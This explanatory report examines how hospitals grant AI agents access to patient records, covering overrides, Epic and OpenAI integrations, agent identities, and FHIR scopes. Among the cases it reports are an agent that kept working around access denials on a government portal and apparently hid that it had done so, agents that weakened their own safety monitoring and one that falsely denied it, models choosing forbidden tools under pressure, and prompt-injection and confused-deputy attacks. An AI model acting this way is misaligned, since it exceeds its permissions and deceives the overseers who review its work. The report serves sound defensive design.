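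The inspectors concluded that the nurse had failed to give the drug as ordered and to monitor the patient. They also faulted the hospital, whose policies did not specify how, or how often, staff should monitor patients after giving them such drugs. The hospital had not thoroughly analysed the causes of the death, added enough safeguards for overrides of paralysing drugs, or reported the death to the state health department. Managers put more weight on the nurse's failure to follow basic procedure, and one said the nurse had gone past many safety points.

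A barcode scanner might have caught the error at the bedside by comparing the vial with the order, but the hospital had not yet introduced scanning in radiology. After the error, the hospital removed vecuronium from the override list. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because emergency teams need it immediately and managers judged that a delay would be more dangerous than another mix-up.

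Federal regulators approved the hospital's plan of correction, which opens with revised policies on transport and monitoring, compulsory online training, and weekly checks of five randomly chosen patient charts per unit. In *Analysis of an Academic Medical Center's Corrective Action Plan*, Stolte, Siwy and colleagues (2024) rated 76% of the plan's actions as low-leverage and only 8% as high-leverage, using a scale from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. They criticised the plan for relying heavily on what people do instead of changing the system around them.

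The override was unnecessary because a pharmacist had approved the right drug ten minutes earlier. Besides skipping a check, it let the nurse take a drug that nobody had ordered. The cabinet normally shows drugs that a doctor has ordered for that patient.

### Emergency refills by a pharmacist

Pharmacists have a much narrower power to help patients who run out of medicine. A person with high blood pressure may take the last tablet on a Saturday, when the doctor's office is closed until Monday. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites a legal review which found that most US states let a pharmacist refill a long-term medicine in this situation. The pharmacist must first make a good-faith effort to reach the prescriber, and the medicine can't be a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller. Arizona and Oklahoma allow such refills only in a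 declared state of emergency.

Utah's rule lets a pharmacist supply enough for 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, of a medicine that the patient currently uses and the pharmacy has on file. The pharmacist cannot start a new drug under this rule, so a doctor has already decided at least once that the patient should take the medicine.

A refill can meet all these conditions and still be unsafe. For example, doctors may need to reduce or stop the diabetes drug metformin if a patient's kidneys fail. A patient whose hospital blood test showed kidney damage last week could still qualify for a refill, because the pharmacy's file lists the drugs it dispensed, not laboratory results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that such missing information matters most in long-term treatment. However, patients who go without their medicine may also come to harm.

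The office cites the refill laws as a precedent for a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions, so it has some interest in stressing how common those laws are. But it concedes that the comparison is limited, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may remember them from earlier visits. The memorandum gives no figures on how often pharmacists use this power or how often a refill does harm, so the case for the power rests on how the rule limits the risk.

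### Conditions set in advance

The three overrides leave very different amounts to the person who uses them:

| | Drug alert | Dispensing cabinet | Emergency refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who overrides | Usually a doctor | Usually a nurse | A pharmacist |
| What they bypass | A software warning | The pharmacist's check of the order | The prescriber's permission |
| When they may do it | When they judge that the warning does not apply | When they judge that the need is urgent | When they cannot reach the prescriber |
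| What they can release | The drug they are ordering | Any drug on the hospital's override list | A non-controlled medicine the patient already takes |
| Limit on the amount | None from the override itself | None from the override itself | In Utah, 30 days' supply or the last quantity |

For emergency refills, as for standing orders, someone has decided in advance which cases qualify. The pharmacist still has to judge whether the effort to reach the doctor was good enough and whether the patient seems well. But a reviewer can check most of the conditions later against the pharmacy's records. It is harder to check whether a doctor was right to dismiss an alert, because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the doctor knew about the patient and what the alternatives were.

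A cabinet's override list is also decided in advance, but it limits only the choice of drug. At Vanderbilt, the list included vecuronium because some patients need it urgently, and the cabinet then released it for a patient who did not need it. In 2019, Rhodes and colleagues proposed a tighter rule that would require the nurse to give a medical reason for the override, which *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* describes as indication-based access. If the cabinet offered vecuronium only for "insertion of a breathing tube", a nurse looking for a sedative might notice the mistake. But a hurried nurse might pick whichever reason opened the drawer, as some staff do when they open records.

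Conditions set in advance work best when the hospital can foresee the cases. Refills are predictable, because patients run out of the same medicines every weekend. Drug combinations were harder to predict in the Philadelphia trial, where the system accepted only one reason for combining the two drugs and anyone with another reason had to telephone. A longer list of accepted reasons might have prevented some of the delays, but no list will cover every patient who needs an unusual combination. Someone with the authority to order must still be able to override the stop quickly for those patients.

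## What access do AI agents have in hospitals today, and what goes wrong?

Most AI agents in hospitals can read far more than they can change. They summarise records, draft text for staff to approve and reschedule appointments. Clinicians still place drug orders, except in a few trials such as Utah's test of AI prescription renewals. Few of the known problems have come from access that hospitals granted on purpose. Staff have brought in unapproved tools, many agents work under a doctor's login, and some agents outside hospitals have kept going after being denied access.

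### Summaries, drafts and appointments

Epic, one of the largest makers of EHR software, offers three AI assistants: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026), Art drafts the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. At one hospital, it also flags unexpected findings in radiology results so that staff follow them up. Emmie answers patients' questions about bills and, at Sutter Health in California, uses their records to answer questions about their health. Emmie can also reschedule appointments, and patients at Ochsner Health have used it to reschedule more than 14,900.

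Penny helps with billing codes, appeals against refused claims and requests for an insurer's approval. At Summit Health, staff accepted 92% of its responses for medication approvals without edits. The drafts may be very good, or staff may have stopped reading them closely. We can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone, just as we can't tell from a high override rate whether doctors were right to dismiss the alerts.

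Hospitals can also build their own agents in Epic's Agent Factory, a drag-and-drop platform announced in March 2026. Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, told MedCity News that the platform applies Epic's existing controls and that new tools sometimes go from idea to use within days or weeks. By comparison, a standing order for nurses needs approval from medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders before use. Adam Farren, who runs the rival EHR company Canvas Medical, praised the approach but doubted that hospitals were ready. He would start with agents that do one narrow job, because complex workflows can go wrong in more places.

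HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes agents that two health systems have built. At Advocate Health, one agent reads a patient's history, medicines, clinical activity and progress notes, then writes a short summary for the pharmacist who verifies medication orders. Other agents there handle parts of infusion scheduling and message patients before treatment. At ECU Health in North Carolina, one agent summarises records for nurses who arrange transfers, and another prepares summaries for discharge meetings.

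The pharmacy agent has read-only access, but it can still contribute to a wrong dose because pharmacists use its summary when they check orders. If the summary leaves out last week's blood test, which showed failing kidneys, the pharmacist might approve a dose that is wrong for the patient. The pharmacist can still open the full record, but the summary is meant to save them from reading all of it.

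ECU Health reports that its transfer agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations (invented facts). The second claim is hard to assess without knowing how staff checked. A nurse may notice an invented heart attack, but noticing a missing allergy would require the chart review that the agent is meant to save.

Agents are also moving into pharmacies and may move into consultations. A health system in South Carolina has extended a voice agent linked to Epic to its pharmacy operations (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*). Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). These visits often end in a prescription or a test, so an agent that conducted them would need either permission to place orders or a clinician to sign them.

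### OpenAI's plugin for Epic

In September 2026, OpenAI announced tools that connect ChatGPT with authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). Clinicians can now query a patient's chart and search public clinical data without leaving ChatGPT, according to *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

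OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the plugin's connection as "currently read-only". Clinicians can use it to look up notes, medicines, conditions, past visits and laboratory results, but it cannot update records, place orders, message patients or override the restrictions on a chart.

Before clinicians can use the plugin, the hospital's Epic team must enable OpenAI's app and approve the types of data it may fetch. These types follow FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records as typed resources, such as a prescription or a test result. A ChatGPT administrator then publishes the plugin to chosen staff roles, and each clinician signs in with their own Epic account. A request can return only data that the hospital has approved for the app and that the clinician is already allowed to open. The administrator's settings in ChatGPT can narrow this access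 but cannot add to it.

This design is cautious, but it limits access by user, not by task. If a doctor asks for one patient's current medicines, the connection could also fetch that patient's notes or another patient's results. OpenAI tells clinicians to use only the information the task needs, so the last step towards least privilege depends on the clinician. The read-only limit also applies only to the link to Epic. If the same workspace has a plugin that sends email, the hospital needs a separate rule about what those emails may contain.

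The doctor treating the unconscious patient with the head wound could ask ChatGPT to list the recorded blood thinners, but the restricted psychiatric notes would stay closed. OpenAI does not explain what happens after the doctor breaks the glass in Epic. If the doctor's account can then open the notes, the plugin might be able to read them too, even though the doctor gave a reason only for their own access.

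The table sorts these agents by the three kinds of permission, as far as their makers and users have described them:

| Agent | Reads | Proposes | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | The patient's record and what people say during the visit | Draft notes and follow-up of radiology findings | No known orders |
| Emmie | The patient's record, bills and appointments | Answers to patients' questions | Reschedules appointments for patients |
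| Penny | Claims and supporting records | Billing codes, appeals and requests to insurers | No known clinical actions |
| Advocate's pharmacy agent | History, medicines, clinical activity and progress notes | Summaries for pharmacists | No known actions |
| Advocate's infusion agents | Infusion charts and schedules | Chart preparation | Parts of scheduling and messages to patients |
| ECU's agents | Patient records | Summaries for nurses and case managers | No known actions |
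| OpenAI's plugin | Whatever the clinician may open, within approved data types | Answers and summaries | Nothing in Epic |

### Agents that reach into other systems

In October 2026 Epic launched Connectors, which let its agents read information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The connectors work with Art, Emmie, Penny and agents that hospitals build themselves. Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's online catalogue from March 2027.

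Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027. Both these incoming connections and the outgoing ones would use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach outside data and tools. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that Epic's Antonia Papajani gave no release month for the incoming connections and did not specify which functions they would open. The functions matter most for least privilege, because a connection that can only search test results poses much less risk than one that can also sign orders.

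Brendan Keeler, an adviser on health data exchange, said in the same discussion that MCP can offer an agent only the functions that the EHR exposes. Some developers therefore have their software click through the EHR's screens as a person would, which sometimes lets it do more. This makes the agent's access harder to limit, because an agent that uses the screens can probably reach everything the logged-in user can, whereas a direct connection can leave out the order form.

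Epic intends to let patients and health systems decide which outside applications may connect, according to its head of research and development, Seth Howard. Large hospitals may have staff who can examine each connection, but a small rural hospital may have nobody with the time.

### Whose name the agent works under

An agent needs an account to open a record. A hospital can let it use a clinician's login, have it share a service account (one that belongs to software instead of a person), or give it its own identity.

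When an agent uses a clinician's login, the existing rules on roles, treatment relationships and blocked records still apply. But the agent can open everything the clinician may open, even if its task needs only one line. If it reads forty records while the doctor is at lunch, the log may show that the doctor read them. A plugin such as OpenAI's can reduce this confusion because the app has its own identifier in Epic in addition to the doctor's sign-in. The hospital could record both, but this would help a reviewer only if the log displayed them.

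A shared service account needs enough access for every job that runs on it, so its permissions tend to grow. It has no treatment relationship with any patient, and the log may show only that "the integration account" opened the record. Hospitals lock the credentials for similar emergency accounts in a cabinet, but software uses the service account all day. Ferrum Health, a health AI company, warns that logs may look normal even after someone has taken over an agent with too much access.

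The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, recommends the third option. The American Hospital Association (2026) calls the Council's guide a must-read for organisations adopting AI. According to Imprivata's (2026) summary, the Council advises giving every agent a unique identity with documented capabilities and boundaries. The hospital can then give an agent less access than the doctor it works for, and shut off one faulty agent without locking out a doctor or stopping other software.

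For the medication agent at 3:10 a.m., the options would work out roughly like this:

| | Doctor's login | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could open | Everything the doctor may open | Whatever any program on the account needs, probably for all patients | This patient's medicines, allergies and test results |
| Whose name is in the log | The doctor's | The account's | The agent's |
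| What a reviewer must still find out | Whether the doctor or the agent opened the record | Which agent acted, and for whom | Which doctor the agent was helping |

Even when an agent has its own identity, the log also needs to name the task and the clinician who requested it. If the log names only the agent, a reviewer can see that the medication agent opened a record, but not who asked it to or why.

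Knowing who took an action matters most after something has gone wrong. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Agentic AI Forces a Reckoning with Identity* gives the example of an agent that manages an employee's inbox and deletes material the company was legally required to keep. The log may not record whether the employee deleted it, the agent made a mistake, or an intruder had taken control. A hospital would face the same uncertainty if an allergy were deleted from a patient's record, and it would need to respond differently in each case. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and so has an interest in the problem, but hospitals already have trouble tracing actions to individuals when staff share passwords.

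### How common agents are, and who approved them

The most detailed figures come from a survey published in September 2026 by Imprivata, which sells access management to hospitals. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 28% of their organisations had AI agents in production, 44% were testing them and 21% planned to introduce them within a year.

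Seventy-two percent of the leaders reported that people in their organisation deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the figure without "at least occasionally", which matters because a hospital where this happened twice counts the same as one where it happens every week. The question also covers AI tools that are not agents, such as an unapproved chatbot, so the figure doesn't show that 72% of hospitals have unauthorised agents with access to patient records.

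Imprivata has a clear interest in the result because it offers a product that registers AI agents, limits their access and finds agents that nobody is managing. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that the survey report ends with a product pitch and omits the fieldwork dates, response rate and recruitment method.

*Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a second survey, in which 70% of 151 health care leaders had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge. This is a different problem, since software written with AI's help isn't necessarily an agent. Still, both surveys suggest that a hospital's list of approved systems is often incomplete, and a hospital can't limit the access of an agent it doesn't know about.

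In the Imprivata survey, according to Brinsa, 35% of the organisations run agents in clinical work under a clinician's delegated identity, 16% use only service accounts and 46% use a mix. Agents therefore act under clinicians' identities at least sometimes in about four out of five organisations. A service account can belong to one agent or to many, so these figures don't show how many hospitals have followed the Council's advice to give each agent its own.

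The leaders' confidence is harder to explain, because some 86% were fairly confident that they could fully control what agents do, but only 17% thought existing ways of managing identity would suffice without changes. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, also highlights the 17% figure. The two answers may be compatible if the leaders expect to make the changes soon, but the question about control concerned the present, and many of the organisations had no agents in production.

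Unapproved deployment was more common where a chief AI officer oversaw AI strategy (73%) than where the chief information officer (54%) or the head of information security (44%) did. These figures are weak grounds for deciding who should run a hospital's AI. Imprivata suggests that dedicated AI leaders may find more of the unapproved deployments that already exist, and hospitals with such leaders probably also use more AI. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 72%, which would require either that nearly all respondents had a chief AI officer in charge or that some other group had a higher rate.

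### The meeting in Ontario

A hospital in Ontario learned about an unapproved AI scribe when the tool emailed hospital staff, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). A physician had left the hospital in June 2023, but nobody removed the physician from the invitation to a regular online meeting about liver patients. The invitation stayed in the physician's personal calendar because the physician had joined the meeting group with a personal email address, contrary to hospital policy.

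In September 2024 a physician who had left the hospital installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool, on a personal device. On 23 September the tool found a hospital meeting in the physician's calendar, joined it without notice and recorded doctors discussing seven patients in the hospital. It then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to people on the invitation, including the physician. The material included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

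The list had 65 recipients. Of these, 53 told the hospital that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The number who received the summary may therefore be lower than 65, the figure news reports tend to give. The hospital asked the former physician to have Otter.ai delete the recording, but the physician did not respond. More than a year after the meeting, the hospital had no confirmation that the company had deleted it.

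Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* treats the tool as an agent. The tool carried out several steps without anyone telling it to attend that meeting, but it apparently followed a fixed routine and had far less freedom than the agents hospitals are now building. It had no access to the EHR and got the information by listening, so even perfect limits on EHR access would not have prevented the breach.

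The invitation remained valid for 15 months after the job that justified it had ended, a kind of failure Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about. An outdated invitation does no harm if the person who holds it stays away, but the tool used this one automatically.

The hospital later blocked such tools on its own network, but this would not have prevented the incident if, as seems likely, the former physician's device was not connected to it. The Commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby for any meeting about patients, which might have prevented the incident because the host must admit each participant. Refusing entry by default does little harm at a meeting. The office also told the hospital to check that departing staff immediately lose all access, including calendar invitations, and to ask the company directly to delete the recording.

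### When a system refuses and the agent continues

Unlike the Ontario tool, which was never refused access, an OpenAI agent was refused several times in June 2026 while researching public health spending on an Australian government statistics portal. According to Brinsa, the agent found another way in, retrieved files that were not public and wrote records to an internal server. Officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". Bettelheim, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, adds that it appeared to try to hide what it had done.

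Nobody had told the agent to break in. The portal held information about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and was not a hospital system. But hospital software constantly denies people access, often by mistake, and staff are used to working around it. An agent that treats a denial as an obstacle to overcome would be dangerous in a hospital, because it could often bypass the denial easily.

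OpenAI has disclosed other cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most from May or June. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two more in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

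These cases show what agents can do, but not how often they do it, because OpenAI's agents carry out a vast number of tasks that nobody reports. The false denial matters especially for hospitals. If a reviewer asks a doctor why they opened a record, the answer is evidence, though sometimes weak. An agent's account of its own actions may be even weaker evidence, so the reviewer needs a log that the agent cannot change.

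*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models chose a harmful tool in nearly 6,000 simulated scenarios. In each, the model had a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool that it had been told not to use. The safe tool kept failing while messages added pressure, such as a deadline or a threatened financial loss. On average, the models chose the harmful tool in about 47% of scenarios under pressure and about 19% without pressure. Under pressure, the rates for individual models ranged from about 10% to 79%.

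The scenarios involved dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not patient records, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The percentages therefore can't predict what a hospital agent would do in 2026. The effect of pressure is more relevant, because pressure is common in a crowded emergency department, where the permitted route may fail while the doctor is busy and the patient is bleeding. Because the results differed widely between models, a hospital should test the model it intends to use, with the permitted tool broken.

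### How an agent differs from a clinician

An AI agent with EHR access and too many permissions is functionally equivalent to a compromised insider, according to Imprivata's (2026) summary of guidance from the Health Sector Coordinating Council. The comparison is fair about the damage such an agent could do but less fair about its behaviour, since an agent with excessive access may work properly for years.

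The best-known difference is that text an agent reads can change what it does. In prompt injection, the agent mistakes part of a document for an instruction. A doctor who finds an odd command in a referral letter would probably ring the sender, but an agent might carry it out. Bettelheim reports that experts warn an outsider could use this to make a doctor's agent look up sensitive information. Ferrum Health cites a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which such attacks on medical language models succeeded 94.4% of the time.

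That figure is alarming and the weakness is real, but the figure measures how often planted text worked in a test. How often anyone plants text in a hospital record is unknown. The result also depends on which models and attacks the researchers chose, and on the defences, some of which limit what a misled agent can reach. People fall for false messages too. As far as is publicly known, neither the Ontario meeting nor the Australian portal involved hostile text.

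It is easier to show that an agent can open records much faster than a person. An agent that opened one record a second, day and night, would take about nine days to open as many patients' records as the Florida employee who sold accident victims' details opened in almost two years. A monthly count of opened records would come too late to stop it. But software can count records as the agent opens them, so if an agent's task concerned only one patient, a hospital could stop it when it reached a fiftieth.

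Agents may also repeat an error across many patients. An agent that misreads a certain kind of medication list may do it every time, while a tired doctor who misreads a dose usually does so once. The evidence for this risk is indirect. At ECU Health, users complained that the discharge summaries were too long, and the hospital fixed them by adjusting the agent's instructions. HLTH rightly describes this as a success, but a bad adjustment could spread through the summaries just as quickly. Once somebody finds the pattern in a repeated error, though, the hospital can search for every affected patient, which is much harder after a hundred unrelated human mistakes.

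The last difference is that an agent has no licence or job to lose. The American trial of warning emails suggested that fear of consequences restrains staff, but there is little reason to expect a similar email to work on an agent. The hospital can change the agent's instructions, restrict it or turn it off, but unless the limits were in place from the start, these measures help only after someone has noticed the problem.

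Yet an agent lacks most of the motives behind known abuse, such as curiosity about a neighbour or debts that a clinic manager could help to pay. People with such motives can still use the agent. An employee might ask it for a colleague's test results instead of looking them up, and if the agent works under a broad service account, it might find results that the employee could not have opened.

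## How can an agent's access be limited to its task?

A hospital can give an agent only part of a doctor's access by allowing an action only if the doctor may take it, the hospital has approved this agent for it, the task requires it, and it concerns the right patient. Existing health data standards can enforce some of these limits, and software outside the model can enforce most of the rest. But these controls can't verify that the information the agent reads is true.

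### The overlap of four sets

Each condition defines a set of permitted actions, such as "read this patient's allergies". Let *C* be what the clinician may do, *A* what the hospital has approved the agent for, *T* what the task needs and *P* what concerns the patient in question. The agent's effective rights *R* are the overlap of the four:

*R* = *C* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* ∩ *P*

For the agent that is checking the unconscious patient's medicines, this works out as follows:

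| Action | Doctor may do it | Agent has approval | Task needs it | Right patient | Agent may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this patient's allergies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare a draft order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send an active order | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Read the restricted psychiatric notes | After an override | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Read the allergies of the patient in the next bed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

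If the doctor breaks the glass, *C* grows but *A* stays the same, so the agent still can't read the psychiatric notes. To let the agent read them, the hospital would have to give it a temporary extra right. The clinician's set matters more when someone with fewer rights uses the agent. For example, a ward clerk who may not open test results should not be able to get them by asking an agent that can.

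The patient set is useful even though the task usually concerns one patient, because a limit to one patient is much easier to enforce than a limit to what the task needs. The EHR records exactly whose chart is open, whereas software has to work out what a task needs from a sentence in everyday language.

### Why a doctor's full rights are too many

If an agent inherits a doctor's access rights, it can reach everything the doctor can. An instruction planted in a referral letter could then cause the agent to misuse any of that access, and so could an ordinary mistake.

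*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. By this definition, an agent can escalate its privileges without bypassing any access control, for example by opening a record that the doctor is allowed to open but the task does not require.

An agent can also get around its limits by calling another agent. Suppose a summary agent can only read, while an ordering agent can prepare orders. If the ordering agent obeys any message from the summary agent, text planted in a note can produce an order even though the summary agent has no right to prepare one. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack. A hospital can prevent it by applying the overlap rule along the whole chain, so that the ordering agent has no more rights than the agent that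 called it.

### From sign-in to expiry

Many health apps get access to records through SMART on FHIR, a standard for requesting and granting limited access to FHIR data. It relies on an access token, a temporary digital pass that the app shows with each request. The token carries scopes, which list the types of data the app may use and what it may do with them. HL7's *App Launch* describes the procedure, which would work like this for an agent:

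1. The hospital registers the agent once with the EHR's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The agent gets its own identifier.
2. The doctor signs in, opens the patient's chart and starts the agent. The EHR passes the agent a code that stands for this session.
3. The agent sends back the code with a list of the scopes it wants.
4. The server applies the hospital's rules and may ask the doctor to confirm. If it agrees, it issues an authorisation code, which usually expires within about a minute.
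5. The agent exchanges that code for an access token. The reply lists the scopes the server has granted, which may differ from those the agent requested. It can also name the patient and give the token's lifetime in seconds.
6. The agent shows the token each time it asks for data, and the EHR checks the request against the scopes.
7. When the token expires, the EHR stops accepting it. The agent needs a new one to continue.

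A token stores the result of an earlier check, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. If the hospital withdraws a doctor's access at 3:20 a.m., a token issued at 3:10 may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes reduce this problem. *Authorization Framework*, documentation from the EHR maker Oracle, presents tokens as a way to enforce frequent checks that access is still valid.

Access token lifetimes vary. CMS cut the default for Blue Button, its service for sharing Medicare claims data with apps, from ten hours to one. HL7's *FHIR 40022*, a request to clarify the standard, quotes a recommendation of at most 300 seconds, apparently for connections between servers. That might well be enough time for an agent to compare two medication lists.

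Even a short-lived token expires at a set time, so it can remain valid after the agent's task ends. If the agent finishes in 40 seconds, a five-minute token leaves it with 260 seconds of access it no longer needs. The software that runs the agent should discard the token as soon as the task ends. A draft extension, *SMART Permission Tickets*, would let an app present a revocable ticket that caps the scopes it can request. According to its *Quickstart* page, the draft is at version 0.1.0 and is not an authorised publication, so hospitals can't rely on it yet.

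The standard also does not automatically notify the agent when the doctor opens another patient's chart, and the agent's token still covers the first patient. This protects the second patient's privacy, but the doctor could mistake the first patient's draft order for the second's, so the draft should show the patient's name prominently.

### The scopes for the night-shift agent

HL7's *SMART App Launch* sets out the current syntax, version 2.2.0:

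`<patient|user|system>/<type of data>.<c|r|u|d|s>[?parameter=value]`

The letters stand for create, read, update, delete and search, and must appear in that order. A scope that begins with `patient/` covers one patient, while `user/` covers whatever the signed-in user may access. The prefix `system/` is for software that runs without a user, such as a program that monitors every laboratory result in a hospital.

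An asterisk stands for every type of data, so `user/*.cruds` gives an agent all the rights the doctor has in that system. The asterisk also covers types that the EHR adds later. An agent that gets `patient/*.rs` today could read the patient's genetic data next year if the hospital starts to offer it through the same connection.

The medication agent could instead request these scopes:

```
launch
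patient/MedicationRequest.rs
patient/MedicationDispense.rs
patient/MedicationStatement.rs
patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
patient/Observation.rs?category=...|laboratory
patient/MedicationRequest.c?status=draft
```

The first line ties the request to the doctor's session. The next three let the agent read prescriptions, what pharmacies supplied, and what the patient is reported to take. The fifth covers allergies and the sixth laboratory results. The dots stand for the address of HL7's list of categories, which appears in full in the real scope. In the last line, the agent requests permission to create drug orders with the status "draft".

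The list leaves out permission to update orders, because an agent that could update a draft order might be able to change its status to active. It also leaves out the data type for clinical notes.

The laboratory filter is broader than the agent's task. An agent looking for a clotting test result could also read an HIV test result. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, warns that such a filter returns every matching record, even one that also belongs to other categories. A hospital could limit the scope to particular tests by their codes, if its EHR supports that.

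### What scopes cannot express

If the EHR stores the hidden medication entry in the psychiatric notes as a prescription, the scope for prescriptions also covers it, and only the EHR's own restrictions keep it from the agent. Scopes delegate part of a user's access, but HL7 explains that they do not define what the user may access. The EHR must therefore restrict the agent separately, so that the agent still cannot read the entry when the doctor breaks the glass.

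The last scope in the list also may not restrict the agent to draft orders. The filter `?status=draft` fits the syntax, but the standard does not guarantee that every EHR will enforce it. HL7 gives a similar example, in which an app that needs to add blood pressure readings gets permission to add any observation. An order tool that has no status setting and saves every order as a draft is safer. The EHR should also reject active orders from the agent's account, in case the tool has a bug.

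Purpose is harder to control. A request for a kidney test result looks the same whether the agent needs it to check a dose or an employee is using the agent to snoop on a colleague. Norway's network already requires a purpose with each request between organisations, but anyone can state a false one, so the stated purpose is useful only if software compares it with the task.

| Limit | Can a scope express it? | What should enforce it |
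|---|---|---|
| One patient only | Yes | The EHR |
| Laboratory results only | Yes, if the EHR supports the filter | The EHR |
| No restricted psychiatric entries | No | The EHR's own restrictions, applied separately to the agent |
| Draft orders only | Not reliably | An order tool that only saves drafts, and a check in the EHR |
| Reading for this purpose only | No | A check that knows the task |
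| A maximum number of records | No | A check that counts them |
| No access after the task ends | No, only after a set time | The software that runs the agent |

### A check outside the model

The checks on purpose, number and timing can run in a separate program between the model and its tools. The model can reach the tools only through this program, which compares each call with the policy and either passes it on or refuses it. For a draft order, the program would check that the order tool is on the agent's list, that the order is for the patient whose chart is open, and that the task is still active.

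If a hospital instead only tells the model to follow the policy, the model may sometimes fail to do so. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each version of a planted instruction had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tried 200 versions would get about two through.

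*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) compared the two approaches in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patient records. One tool returned names, addresses and other identifiers, and two others returned clinical data without them. Some tasks, such as checking a patient's date of birth, needed the identifiers, while others, such as grading kidney disease, did not.

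DeepSeek V4 Pro opened identifiers in 24.4% of the trials that didn't require them, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. A strict written policy reduced these rates to between 1.3% and 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily, and GPT-5.5 almost never did unless its instructions encouraged it to gather everything.

Most of the trials used pushy requests. With a plain request, the three weaker models opened unnecessary identifiers 0.3–1.3% of the time, but the rate rose to 43–76% when the user claimed, without proof, to have approval for every tool. Even under the strictest policy, roughly half or more of the unnecessary accesses did not show up in the agent's answer, so a hospital that reads only the answers would miss them.

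Lee and colleagues then applied three kinds of check to 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had tried to make under the strict policy:

| Who checks the call | Unnecessary calls allowed (of 1,356) | Necessary calls refused (of 3,832) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 12 | 48 |
| A different model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule could hardly fail, because it used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. They also gave both models the criterion behind those labels. The experiment therefore shows that a check works very well once someone has decided what each task needs, but not how well software can make that decision. It also did not test whether an agent would try to get around a refusal.

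The check should also cover what a tool returns. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes an agent that helps decide whether to approve a scan of the lower back. The agent calls a tool to see whether the patient is eligible, and the tool returns the full member record, including the social security number, address and claims history. The call is legitimate, but the tool should return only the information needed for the decision.

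### Who writes the policy

A hospital administrator can write the access rules in advance. Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare*, built a system with rules that use attributes such as role, sensitivity and time. They report that it decided 99.1% of 200 simulated requests correctly, in 12.3 milliseconds on average. The percentage can't be exact, since 198 correct decisions would be 99.0% and 199 would be 99.5%.

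The rules themselves are a bigger problem. Fixed rules are predictable, but they can block access that a clinician needs. In one example, a cardiologist may read heart data only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., which would shut out the cardiologist on call at 3:10 a.m. Another rule rates the sensitivity of each item a user opens from 1 to 5, multiplies the sum of the ratings by the number of accesses, and ends a cardiologist's session if the score exceeds 20. Three items of sensitivity 3 give (3 + 3 + 3) × 3 = 27, so the third item would end the session.

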